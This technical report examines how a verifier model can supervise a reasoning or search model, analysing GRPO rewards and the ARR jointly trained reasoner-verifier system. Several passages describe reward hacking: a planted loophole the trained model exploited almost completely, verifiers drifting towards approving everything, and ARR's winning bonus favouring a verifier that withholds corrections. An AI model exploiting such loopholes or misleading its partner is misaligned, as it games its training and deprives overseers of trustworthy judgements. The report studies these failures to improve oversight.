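# Supervising a reasoning model with a jointly trained adversarial verifier, compared with debate and other oversight schemes

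## What it takes for one model to supervise another

Supervising an AI model means judging its work, then accepting the answer, sending it back, or adjusting the model to improve its future answers. People can do this for short answers, but for long technical work they are slow and expensive, and sometimes they cannot do it at all. Developers therefore increasingly use a second model, called a verifier, which reads what the first model wrote and returns a verdict, a written critique, or both. Papers call the first model a generator, a policy or a prover; this report calls it the reasoner.

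Developers can finish training the verifier before the reasoner's training starts, or train the two in the same run so that each adapts to the other. Some joint schemes give the two partly opposed objectives. Whether anyone should rely on a verifier trained this way depends on how the reasoner learns and on what relying on the verifier means.

### A reasoning model that searches

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training such a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek scored only the final answers and formatting, not the working. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition,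 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Such a model is still limited to the information it learned in training. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) connects one to a search engine. When the model lacks a fact, it writes a query between two markers. Generation pauses while software runs the query and adds the retrieved passages to the model's context. The model then reasons about the passages and either searches again or answers, up to a fixed number of actions. The training loss covers only the tokens the model wrote, not the retrieved ones.

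Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* that when a question needs two linked facts, the model cannot form its second query until it has read the first passage, because that passage supplies the name to search for.

In an invented example of how this goes wrong, a question asks for the birthplace of the director of the 1961 film *The Glass Harbour*, who is Ilse Varden, from Turin. The reasoner searches for "The Glass Harbour director" and finds an article about a 1998 remake with the same title, directed by Peter Colm. It claims that Colm directed the film, searches for his birthplace, and answers "Leeds". Everything after the first search follows from the documents, so a checker that compared each claim with the retrieved text, but not with the year in the question, would find no error.

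### From a score to a training update

Most of the systems in this literature turn scores into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The reasoner makes a group of attempts at one question, and each attempt i gets a reward r_i. Its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage is relative, comparing an attempt only with other attempts at the same question.

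Suppose the reasoner tries the film question four times. In the middle columns, the reward comes from an answer key. In the last two columns, it comes from a verifier that wrongly approves the second attempt, perhaps because that attempt quotes Colm's biography neatly.

| Attempt | Reward from key | Advantage | Reward from verifier | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds Varden, answers Turin | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
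| 2. Finds Colm, answers Leeds, quotes a source | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 3. Finds Colm, answers Leeds, no source | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 4. Gives no answer | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

With the key, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct attempt gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73. (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that a variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but skips the division, which here would give 0.75 for the correct attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one.) One wrong verdict makes training push towards the well-sourced wrong answer as hard as towards the right one.

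If all four attempts score alike, every advantage is zero and the reasoner learns nothing from the group, even when all four are wrong. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain the decisions of access-control rules but rewarded only the word "allow" or "block". The model soon got that word right every time, so 137 of the 150 training steps provided no signal, even though its explanations still had many flaws.

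### Outcome rewards, process rewards and false acceptance

The table shows outcome rewards, which depend only on the final answer. GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token of the attempt, so the search for Colm's birthplace, a sensible query given what came before it, is penalized as much as the query that fetched the remake. An attempt can also be rewarded by luck. If Colm also came from Turin, attempt 2 would earn full marks despite identifying the wrong man. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) train a reasoner and a verifier together on search questions in their ARR system. In *Adversarial Yet Cooperative*, they argue that search is more exposed to these problems than mathematics because the answer also depends on the retriever and on documents that may conflict.

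Process rewards also score intermediate steps, such as a query, a claim or a critique. In the version tested in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones, so a bad query is also penalised for the poor steps it leads to. These scores are hard to get. Venktesh, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, call manual labelling of steps time-consuming and infeasible. Even in PRM800K, a carefully human-labelled set of mathematical steps, about 20% of the labels are wrong, according to *DeepSeekMath*.

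Some models that score another model's work output only a number, and others write out a check before the verdict. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a word problem in which two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off if bundled. One solution treats $10 as the price of both services together, so it gets $8 for the bundle instead of $16. A number-only verifier gave this solution 0.999 out of 1, while a verifier that wrote out its checking found the mistake and gave it 0.0015.

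A verifier makes a false acceptance when it approves wrong work. A single false acceptance does limited harm when a person is just reading answers, but it does more in training, which makes whatever earned the reward more frequent. This can lead to reward hacking, where the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) demonstrates this in a small experiment. The model had to replace a string of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier ones were wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, although only 2.2% of the answers were correct. The experiment shows that training can exploit a loophole almost completely, but it is weak evidence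 of how often a model would find one unaided, because the researchers planted this loophole and showed the model examples of its use beforehand.

### Why a fixed verifier goes stale

Developers usually train a verifier on a collection of right and wrong solutions. According to Zhang and colleagues, these usually come from one fixed model. The reasoner changes as it trains against the verifier, and its new mistakes may look nothing like the ones in the collection. Mistakes that the verifier misses earn reward, so they become more common. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, makes the general point that training moves the model towards cases where the verifier is wrong, so a one-time correction stops working after the next round of training.

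DeepSeek warned in *DeepSeekMath* that an old reward model may not be enough to supervise the current reasoner, and tried retraining the reward model on fresh outputs mixed with 10% of older data. A year later, in *DeepSeek-R1*, it avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, on the grounds that they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training and take a lot of resources to retrain. It did use one for general helpfulness, but applied the preference reward only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps.

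Researchers disagree about how bad the problem is. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) sorts earlier work into two camps. In one, training tolerates verifier noise of up to 20%, and any hacking comes from the starting model. In the other, training amplifies hacking or collapses. The paper's experiments suggest a way to reconcile them. At a fixed rate of false acceptance, hacking rose with the number of questions on which the verifier accepted the same wrong answer. The reasoner can learn little from scattered errors, but if the verifier errs in a consistent way, such as by passing any claim that matches some retrieved page, the reasoner can learn a strategy that works across questions.

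Joint training is meant to keep the verifier from falling behind the reasoner. *RL Tango* (2025) alternates between blocks of training steps for the reasoner and for the verifier, and rewards the verifier when its final verdict agrees with the answer key. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) also argue against fixed critics, which they say "drift with the policy", and want a verifier that learns to catch subtler errors as the reasoner improves. They warn, however, that joint training could lead the verifier towards approving everything while the reasoner learns to write steps that look plausible but have little content.

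### Two questions and five tests

Most papers on joint training mainly report that the reasoner improved. Liu and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.0% to 61.3%. *RL Tango* reports an average relative gain of 25.5% over training on outcome rewards alone, across five competition-level mathematics benchmarks. These gains show that the verifier raises the reasoner's accuracy, but they don't show whether the verifier's judgement can be trusted.

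A verifier can help train a reasoner without being able to supervise it, because in both systems the reasoner also gets reward from the answer key. The verifier's scores distinguish between attempts that the key would mark alike, and they can do that usefully while being wrong fairly often. Jayadas and colleagues show how little judgement a useful reward can require. They trained a very small search model with three rewards, and partial credit for overlapping words beat the all-or-nothing match in every run, even when they measured success by all-or-nothing match. Counting shared words raised accuracy, although a word count could not supervise a model. Liu and colleagues drop the verifier once training ends. *RL Tango* does test its verifier separately, on a public benchmark for finding faulty steps, which is closer to what a supervisor needs.

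Reliable supervision, then, asks more of a verifier than a better reasoner. Five tests cover most of it:

1. It ranks right work above wrong work on what the reasoner produces now.
2. It still does so after the reasoner has trained against it.
3. Its stated reasons are true, as well as its verdict.
4. It works where there is no answer key.
5. It works when the reasoner is the more capable of the two.

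Selection error measures how well a verifier ranks outputs. It is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two outputs, with ties counting as half, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Arunkumar and colleagues could compute it against exact ground truth because their access rules allow a program to list every valid reason for every decision. The verifier that checked only "allow" or "block" had a selection error of 0.504 on explanations, even though it judged decisions without error. A selection error therefore means little unless the reader knows what counted as worse. In the film example, a verifier that checks only for "Turin" cannot distinguish a reasoner that found Varden from one that picked Colm and reached the right answer by luck.

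A verifier's good score before training does not settle the second test. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of how judge models get hacked, starts with six judges whose accuracies on the reasoner's own answers are between 0.93 and 0.99. The second test requires an independent check that runs alongside the verifier during training. *SeekJudge* (2026) did this for agents that operate a computer, judging every attempt with both the reward model and a fixed set of rules. Over 75 training steps with a reward model called CUAJudge, the rules did not confirm 25.0 percentage points of the rise in CUAJudge's pass rate. The figure was 4.2 points for the paper's own system, SeekJudge, and 2.9 for a third system, OS-Themis.

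Moya and colleagues prove that the training logs cannot reveal whether some of the accepted answers are wrong. The record of prompts, answers and verdicts looks the same either way, because the verdicts never depended on the difference. Correctness labels from outside can distinguish the two cases, and not many may be needed. In the digit task, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers and correcting the training accordingly brought correctness to 95.2%.

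A verifier's reasons matter because the reasoner may act on them. Suppose the verifier rejects "Leeds" because Colm's biography is unreliable. The verdict is right, but the actual mistake is that Colm is the wrong director, and the reasoner will now look for a better biography of him. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) examined 1,309 cases in which a model correctly judged hardware code to be faulty, and found that 94% of the explanations named the real defect. Some weaker reviewers caught bugs mainly by rejecting nearly everything, and cited defects that did not exist. *Judging the Justification* (2026) gives a smaller example in which two judgements both favoured the better answer, but one also accepted the worse answer's faulty unit conversion as correct.

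The fourth test matters most in practice. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning works where an exact checker exists, such as final answers in mathematics or unit tests in code, and that elsewhere developers rely on learned rewards, which are fragile. A verifier may need an answer key during training but not afterwards. That is a weaker achievement than training without one, and it leaves open whether the verifier's skill carries over to questions for which nobody could have written an answer key.

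Relative size alone is weak evidence of whether a verifier can supervise a stronger reasoner. Liu and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier for their 7-billion-parameter reasoner, but the verifier had an answer key. Without one, a weak verifier may be unable to rework the problem and have to judge the argument by how convincing it looks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a made-up trace of what a program does easily fools a reviewer who is not running the code. Debate is meant to help by having two models argue opposing sides before a judge, who may be weaker than both. In recursive oversight, further models, or people working with them, check the checker's work. The hope is to break a judgement that nobody could make unaided into smaller ones that somebody can make.

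## A verifier for a model that searches: the ARR system

Adversarial Reasoning RAG, or ARR, puts a verifier between the reasoner and its search engine, and trains the reasoner and verifier in the same run. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a language model retrieved documents to work from.) Xu and colleagues, of East China Normal University, Baidu and Southeast University, posted the paper in January 2026 and published it that July in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics venue. They argue that a model reasoning alone over partial, conflicting or misleading documents can amplify its own errors. They add that asking the model to check itself helps little, because language models struggle to find flaws in their own logic.

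ARR's verifier gives the reasoner written advice, while an answer key, not the verifier, determines the rewards for both models. If the verifier wrongly approves a claim, it may mislead the reasoner in that dialogue, but training does not reward the reasoner for the approval. This removes one route to reward hacking and puts less pressure on the verifier than using its verdict as the reward would.

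### One turn of the dialogue

Each model has four actions and marks each one with its own tags.

| Model | Action | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoner | think | Reasoning from the question and the evidence so far |
| Reasoner | search | A query for the search engine |
| Reasoner | verify | Its own assessment of the feedback it has just received |
| Reasoner | answer | A proposed answer, which ends its part |
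| Verifier | verify | A check of the query, the documents and the reasoning |
| Verifier | selected_doc | The number of the document to pass on |
| Verifier | response | Supporting evidence or a critique |
| Verifier | final_answer | Its own answer, after reading the reasoner's |

A turn begins when the reasoner thinks and writes a query. The search engine returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which go to the verifier with the query and the reasoning so far. If the verifier finds the query useful, it picks the most relevant passage and writes a short reply that combines the passage with its own reasoning. If it finds the query ineffective, it is prompted to skip the selection and explain what is wrong. The reasoner assesses the verifier's response, thinks again, and either searches again or answers. Xu and colleagues allow up to five turns.

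For the film question from the previous section, the first search for "The Glass Harbour director" might return an article on the 1998 remake, an article on the 1961 original, and an irrelevant result. A good verifier would use the year in the question to select the second article and give the director's name as Ilse Varden. The reasoner would then search for Varden's birthplace, and the verifier would forward a biography that gives it as Turin.

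When the reasoner proposes an answer, the verifier checks it and writes its own answer, which may differ. A third prompt then gives the whole transcript to a "final predictor", which writes the answer the system returns. The final predictor is the same model as the reasoner, so the verifier cannot block an answer it objects to.

The verifier has more power earlier on, because it decides what the reasoner reads. Xu and colleagues want it to give the reasoner one passage, to avoid overloading the reasoner and to let it trace each piece of feedback to its evidence. But if the verifier picks the article on the remake, the reasoner never receives the article on the original and cannot compare the two in its own verify step.

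The prompts are also narrower than the system's description. Xu and colleagues describe a verifier that finds logical gaps and unsupported claims, but during a search turn they prompt it to assess "whether the query effectively contributes to answering the question". The adversarial part of ARR is in the rewards. Neither prompt includes an instruction to oppose the other model, and the reasoner's prompt refers to its partner as a retriever.

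### Scoring the two answers

Each model earns an outcome reward for its own answer:

reward = F1(own answer, key) + λ × max(bin(own F1 − other model's F1), 0)

F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the key. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the key) and recall (the share of the key's words that are in the answer). If the key is "Turin", "Turin" scores 1 and "Leeds" scores 0. "Turin, Italy" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.67.

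The second term is a bonus for beating the other model, and λ sets its size. The function bin sorts the difference between the two scores into a few buckets, so that a trivial difference in wording earns no bonus. The losing model gets no penalty. Xu and colleagues don't give the value of λ or the number of buckets. They expect the bonus to help GRPO by spreading out the rewards within a group of attempts, especially on questions of moderate difficulty, where several attempts might otherwise score the same.

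A known risk of using F1 as a reward in search training is that the agent learns not to answer. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) reports that this happened with plain F1, because a missing answer and a wrong answer both scored zero. Small penalties for omitting a search or an answer, weighted at 0.1 each, fixed this, and the agent then did better than one trained on exact matches. ARR's formula has no such penalty, but its F1 score stayed above Search-R1's throughout training, so such a collapse does not seem to have occurred.

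### Scoring the critique

The outcome reward does not depend on what the verifier wrote along the way. For that, Xu and colleagues add a process term, which applies only to the tokens of the verifier's critique, such as its verify and response passages:

process term = F1(reasoner's answer, key) × clarity × impact

clarity = exp(−H) × D × S

H is the average entropy of the tokens in the passage. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and rises as more alternatives become plausible, so exp(−H) is 1 if the model is certain of every token in the passage and falls towards 0 as its uncertainty grows. D is 1 if the documents retrieved in that turn contain the key's answer and 0 if they do not, so the verifier is neither rewarded nor penalized when the search engine fails to find the answer. S is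 +1 if the verifier's passage contains the answer and −1 if it does not.

Impact depends on how the reasoner's entropy changed over the last three turns of the dialogue. The system ignores changes below a threshold, gives the resulting pattern a fixed score, and averages the scores over the reasoner's monitored actions.

| Pattern of the reasoner's entropy | Score |
|---|---|
| Falls steadily | 1.0 |
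| Rises, then falls | 0.8 |
| Stays flat | 0.6 |
| Falls, then rises | 0.4 |
| Rises steadily | 0.2 |

Suppose the verifier's remark about the year makes the reasoner less certain for a turn, and Varden's biography then resolves the doubt. The reasoner's entropy rises and then falls, a pattern that scores 0.8. If the verifier's reply about the biography has an entropy of 0.5, then exp(−0.5) is 0.607, and the process term for that reply is one of the following.

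| What happened | Calculation | Process term |
|---|---|---|
| Reply contains "Turin", reasoner answers "Turin" | 1 × 0.607 × 1 × (+1) × 0.8 | +0.485 |
| Same, but reasoner answers "Turin, Italy" | 0.67 × 0.607 × 1 × (+1) × 0.8 | +0.32 |
| Reply omits "Turin", reasoner answers "Turin" anyway | 1 × 0.607 × 1 × (−1) × 0.8 | −0.485 |
| Documents do not contain "Turin" | D = 0 | 0 |
| Reasoner answers "Leeds" | F1 = 0 | 0 |

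The fourth row covers the verifier's most valuable contribution, its first reply, which redirected the reasoner from the remake to the original. The documents in that turn were about the film and probably did not mention Turin, so the process term for that reply is zero. When a question needs two linked facts, the process term mostly rewards the turn in which the answer appears, and the correction that made that turn possible gets credit only through the outcome reward.

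For each question, Xu and colleagues sample five dialogues and use GRPO to convert each model's outcome rewards into advantages. They then add the process term to the advantage of the verifier's critique tokens. Because they add it after the conversion, its weight relative to the outcome reward depends on how much the outcome rewards in that group vary, so a process term of 0.485 is not equivalent to 0.485 of outcome reward.

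ARR gives process rewards only to the critic. The reasoner's queries and claims all receive the same advantage, that of the whole dialogue, and ARR relies on better criticism to improve the reasoner's steps.

### Why falling entropy should mean progress

The impact scores are based on the idea that a search agent starts out uncertain, gathers evidence and then settles on an answer. Xu and colleagues offer a proof that in an ideal system both the uncertainty about the answer and the entropy of the agent's actions fall steadily. The proof assumes that the agent writes queries to gain as much information as possible, and that the retrieved documents provide information about the right answer.

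Call the right answer Y, the agent's knowledge before turn t s_t, its action a_t and the retrieved documents d_t. The first step concerns the uncertainty about Y:

H(Y | s_{t+1}) = H(Y | s_t, a_t) − I(Y; d_t | s_t, a_t)

The last term is the mutual information, the average amount by which the documents reduce uncertainty about Y, and it cannot be negative. The agent chooses its action using only s_t, so the action adds no information about Y. The uncertainty after the turn is therefore no higher than before it.

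The second step splits the entropy of the action, H(a_t | s_t), into the mutual information between the action and Y, and the entropy that remains once Y is given, H(a_t | Y, s_t). The mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty about Y, H(Y | s_t). Xu and colleagues assume the remaining entropy is close to zero, because a trained agent that knew the answer would act almost deterministically. The entropy of the agent's actions is then at most approximately H(Y | s_t), which falls as evidence accumulates.

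This falls short of what the proposition claims, because the agent's entropy can rise while its upper bound falls. If the bound goes from 2.0 to 1.5 to 1.0, the entropy could still go from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.7. The second step has a deeper problem. The agent never sees Y, and the first step relies on the agent acting from s_t alone. Knowing Y would then not help an observer predict the action, so H(a_t | Y, s_t) equals H(a_t | s_t). Assuming that H(a_t | Y, s_t) is near zero therefore means assuming that H(a_t | s_t) is too, which leaves almost no entropy to reduce.

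The assumptions also exclude the cases that call for a verifier. Xu and colleagues justify ARR by the danger of misleading documents, but they assume in the proof that documents are informative. In the film example, the article on the remake makes the reasoner more confident in the wrong director. Token entropy measures only this confidence, so it could fall smoothly until the reasoner answers "Leeds".

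The experimental support is better than the proof. Xu and colleagues examined Search-R1 dialogues of at least three turns and found that those with steadily falling entropy were more often correct. During training, the share of dialogues whose entropy fell, either steadily or after an initial rise, grew from 51.7% to 69.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 51.7% to 58.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. In ARR, entropy was consistently lower in the third turn than in earlier turns. These are correlations, and easy questions could explain part of them, since a model is likely to be both confident and correct on those. Falling entropy is therefore a reasonable sign of progress, but these results do not show that a verifier that makes a reasoner more confident also makes it more accurate.

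### What the rewards encourage

The incentives described below are inferred from the formulas. Xu and colleagues do not discuss them or report anything that shows whether their verifiers acted on them.

The test checks only whether the verifier's reply contains the answer string, not what the reply says about it. Both "Varden was born in Turin" and "The biography gives Turin, but it is unreliable and you should disregard it" pass. If the reasoner answers "Turin" anyway, the bad critique earns the same +0.485 as the good one, given equal entropy. A reply that lists every city in the documents would also pass, but one that says only "Document 2 answers your question" fails, even when Document 2 names Turin. The term thus trains the verifier to repeat likely answers, which helps the reasoner but is a different skill from judging whether a claim has support.

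A critique that misleads the reasoner incurs no process penalty. If the verifier leaves out Turin and the reasoner consequently answers "Leeds", the reasoner's F1 is zero, which makes the whole term zero. The penalty of −0.485 applies only when the reasoner finds the right answer despite the omission. Xu and colleagues multiplied the term by F1 so that the verifier would get no credit for critiques that lead to wrong conclusions. This works, but it also cancels the penalty when the omission does harm. The outcome reward only partly makes up for this, because it penalizes the verifier for its own wrong answers, not for misleading the reasoner.

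The bonus can even favour misleading the reasoner. Suppose the verifier answers "Turin" in all five dialogues on a question. The reasoner also answers "Turin" in four of them, but in the fifth the verifier withholds its doubts about Colm until the end, so the reasoner answers "Leeds". Let λ be the bonus for a complete win.

| Dialogue | Verifier's outcome reward | Outcome advantage | Process term | Total on the critique |
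|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four in which the reasoner is right | 1 | −0.5 | +0.485 | −0.015 |
| One in which the reasoner is wrong | 1 + λ | +2.0 | 0 | +2.0 |

The value of λ makes no difference here because dividing by the standard deviation rescales the rewards. If only the bonus varies within the group, a tiny bonus produces the same advantages as a large one. Even the highest possible process term, 1.0, would bring the helpful critiques only to +0.5. Training would then make the unhelpful dialogue more likely, whether the verifier withheld the correction or the reasoner ignored it.

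The incentive to withhold help is weaker on harder questions, because the verifier's own mistakes cause most of the variation in its reward. Suppose both models are right in two dialogues, only the verifier is right in one, and both are wrong in two. With λ at 0.2, the outcome advantages are +0.68, +1.06 and −1.21. Adding the process term raises the helpful critiques to +1.17, slightly above the +1.06 for winning alone. The incentive to withhold help is therefore strongest on questions that are easy for the verifier, where its help would be most reliable. Xu and colleagues want the models to challenge each other "not for winning the debate, but for a shared objective", and a bonus for winning is somewhat at odds with that aim.

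The term rewards confidence without checking whether the evidence justified it. With the pattern score at 0.8 and a correct final answer, a reply that contains "Turin" scores 0.72 if its entropy is 0.1 and 0.18 if its entropy is 1.5. When the reply omits the answer, confidence increases the penalty, which is sensible. But the impact score then has the reverse of its intended effect, because the verifier loses 0.485 for an omission if the reasoner's entropy rose and then fell, and only 0.12 if it rose throughout.

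Late corrections also score poorly. If the reasoner grows steadily surer of Colm and the verifier objects only in the last of the three turns, its entropy falls and then rises. That pattern scores 0.4, half as much as an early objection, even if the late objection corrects the answer. During training, the F1 factor limits all these rewards for confidence to dialogues that end with a good answer. After training, there is no answer key, and a verifier that has learned to sound certain may do so in every dialogue.

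### How much ARR improves the answers

Xu and colleagues trained ARR on two question sets, Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA, and tested it on those and five others. NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA contain general questions, while the questions in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle require several linked facts. The researchers compared ARR with three single-model search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and WebSeer, all using the same search engine and documents. The scores below are the percentage of answers that match the key exactly, averaged over the seven sets, for Qwen language models with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters.

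| System | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARR | 38.6 | 45.0 | 49.8 |
| Best single-model baseline | 34.8 (WebSeer) | 41.0 (ReSearch) | 44.1 (WebSeer) |
| Search-R1 | 32.4 | 39.2 | 42.2 |
| Search-R1, better of two attempts | 36.7 | 43.1 | 46.3 |

The gains over the best baseline are 3.8, 4.0 and 5.7 points. Each test used 512 randomly chosen questions, or 125 for Bamboogle, which gives the seven-set average a standard error of about one point. Luck in the choice of questions is therefore unlikely to explain the gains, although it could explain some of the small differences on single sets. Xu and colleagues write that ARR beats every baseline on every set, but their table has one exception, 2WikiMultiHopQA with the 7-billion-parameter model, where WebSeer scored 41.7 and ARR 41.5.

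The last row tests whether ARR does better simply because two models get two chances. It gives Search-R1 two attempts at each question and counts the question as correct if either is right, a measure called pass@2. This favours Search-R1, because always choosing the right attempt would require the answer key. ARR still scored higher on all seven sets with all three models, though sometimes by only a fraction of a point. This is good evidence that the dialogue does more than add a second guess. The comparison does not equalise the amount of computation, since ARR trains two models and may run five rounds of critique before its final pass.

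The baselines may be somewhat weak. Xu and colleagues' figures for Search-R1 are close to those Jin and colleagues reported for models already tuned to follow instructions. Those models averaged 38.5 or 39.6 at 7 billion parameters, depending on the training algorithm. But Jin and colleagues got 43.1 by starting from the base model and using a different algorithm, PPO. Against that figure, ARR's lead at 7 billion parameters would be about 2 points, though the two papers used different samples of questions. Other search agents, some older than ARR, have done better with the smallest model. *Verbal-R3* (2026) lists five systems, including its own, that average between 41.0 and 45.4 on the same seven sets with Qwen2.5-3B, compared with ARR's 38.6. The figures for the other four come from their own papers, so this comparison is also loose.

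Xu and colleagues retrained ARR without the bonus and then without the process term to find out which parts of the reward matter. They report F1 for each question set, and the scores below are averages over the sets.

| Average F1 | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARR | 47.2 | 53.1 | 57.5 |
| Without the bonus for winning | 45.1 | 50.9 | 56.7 |
| Without the process term | 44.4 | 48.0 | 54.6 |
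| Best single-model baseline | 43.7 | 48.7 | 52.2 |

The process term contributed more than the bonus at every model size. At 7 billion parameters, it accounted for ARR's entire advantage over WebSeer, since ARR without it scored slightly lower than WebSeer. Removing the process term hurt most on questions that require linking facts. On the 7-billion model, F1 fell from 27.3 to 21.9 on MuSiQue and from 54.2 to 45.2 on HotpotQA. Removing the bonus also lowered the average at every size, though by less than a point on the 8-billion model, so the bonus helped accuracy on balance despite any bad incentive it creates.

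It remains unclear why the process term works. Xu and colleagues removed the whole term at once, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the entropy scores from that of the simple check that the verifier relays the answer when the documents contain it. That check alone might explain much of the gain. A verifier that reliably finds "Turin" in three passages and passes it to the reasoner would raise F1 even if falling entropy were uninformative. Retraining with exp(−H) and the impact score both fixed at 1 would show how much of the gain comes from the check alone.

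### The verifier's own record

All of these figures measure the system's answers. The January paper reports no error rate for the verifier, either for approving wrong work or for rejecting right work, and it does not assess whether the critiques were true. ARR's verifier never issues a plain accept or reject, so its errors are harder to count, but the transcripts allow some estimates. Among cases where the reasoner's answer is wrong, the share in which the verifier's own answer repeats it is a rate of false acceptance. When exactly one of the three passages contains the right answer, anyone can count how often the verifier selected it. Withheld corrections could also be counted from the transcripts, as dialogues in which the verifier's own answer was right but none of its replies had stated it.

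These counts would also show whether ARR's verifier drifts towards approving everything, which Liu and colleagues warn may happen to a jointly trained checker. ARR's training curves show F1, which can keep rising even if the verifier drifts this way, because the reasoner learns from the answer key regardless of what the verifier does.

Xu and colleagues observed that the entropy of the verifier's replies differed sharply between dialogues that ended correctly and those that ended wrongly. If the difference is reliable, an operator without an answer key could treat high entropy as a reason to call in a person. Xu and colleagues did not test it as an alarm, which would require reporting how many wrong answers it catches and how many right ones it flags. The signal might also weaken with more training, since the process term rewards the verifier for lower entropy.

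The experiments did not test the verifier against deliberate deception. The documents came from a copy of Wikipedia with no planted falsehoods, and the reasoner earned no reward for getting a wrong answer approved. Each experiment used a single backbone model, so the verifier never had to check a reasoner larger than itself. Every question had a short factual answer that a program could look for in a passage, and the process term uses that answer to score the reasoner, check the documents and check the critique. Xu and colleagues correctly say that the term requires no external scoring model, but it depends heavily on having the correct answers.

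They also did not compare the jointly trained verifier with a fixed one. Both of their reduced versions still update the two models together, and the single-model baselines have no separate verifier. They could have used an ordinary Qwen model, with the same prompt and no further training, as the verifier while training the reasoner as before. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of ARR's gain comes from training the verifier alongside the reasoner and how much comes from having a second model read the documents first.

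## Judging a search query and an intermediate claim

ARR scores a critique largely by whether it passes on the right answer. A supervisor also needs to judge each search query and each intermediate claim, which take separate checks. A query is good if it retrieves useful evidence, but this depends partly on the search engine, so a sensible query can fail and a careless one can succeed. A claim is good if the evidence supports it, but the evidence may itself be wrong or about something else.

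Passing the first check does not guarantee passing the second. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) report that when the first search had already found the right passage for a question needing a single fact, Search-R1 answered correctly 62.3% of the time and their own model 61.0%. Exact matching rejects some right answers because of their wording, but both models still failed often despite having the right passage.

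Checking the reasoning alone does not work either. Kim and colleagues sampled 128 attempts per question and had two existing checkers, one for mathematics and one for general reasoning, pick the best attempt. The checkers' choices got worse as they were given more attempts to choose from, and were often worse than a simple majority vote. Kim and colleagues attribute this to such checkers rewarding coherent arguments whether or not the documents support them.

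### Looking for the answer in the documents

The easiest label to obtain for a query records whether the retrieved documents contain the correct answer. *DeepRetrieval* (2025) divides rewards for queries into those based on retrieval (such as recall, the share of relevant documents found), those based on the answer the model then writes, and combinations of the two. RRR, a method that combines them, rewards both answer quality and the presence of the answer in the documents. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Q-PRM*, used it as a baseline for training a model to rewrite questions before searching. With RRR, exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 30.4% without rewriting to 33.6%. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, it went from 46.8% to 47.0%, which is not a meaningful gain on 500 questions.

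A string match can approve a true claim that rests on the wrong page. An article about the 2006 Winter Olympics contains "Turin", but is no evidence that Ilse Varden was born there. The match also rejects good queries, such as the one that finds the article on the 1961 film. ARR's string-match rule has the same problem. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGNRAG*, label sets of documents in a way that could fix this. One label records whether the documents contain the answer, and another whether they support the whole chain of reasoning. The film article would count towards the second label, but someone has to know the chain to assign it.

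### Trying out what follows from a step

Another method scores a step by having the model finish the attempt several times from that point and taking the share of completions that reach the right answer. It doesn't examine the step's content. It needs an answer key and a lot of computation, but no annotators.

Ye and colleagues apply it to query rewriting. At each step, their model can split a question, resolve an ambiguity, make the question more general or add detail. They then complete the rewriting several times at random and average this reward:

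reward = score of the answer from the rewritten query − score of the answer from the original query

If the original question leads to an answer scoring 0.4 and the rewritten question leads to one scoring 0.9, the reward is 0.5. Subtracting the original score keeps rewrites from earning a high reward just because the question is easy. Ye and colleagues also train their checker only to rank steps for the same question, because absolute scores depend too much on what the answering model already knows.

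With a 7-billion-parameter rewriter, their method reached 51.0% on AmbigQA against RRR's 47.0%, but only 34.2% against 33.6% on HotpotQA. The test in a commercial Chinese search system was more interesting because professional annotators judged the queries themselves, which is rare in this work. They preferred the method's rewritten query in 57.3% of cases and the existing model's in 13.6%.

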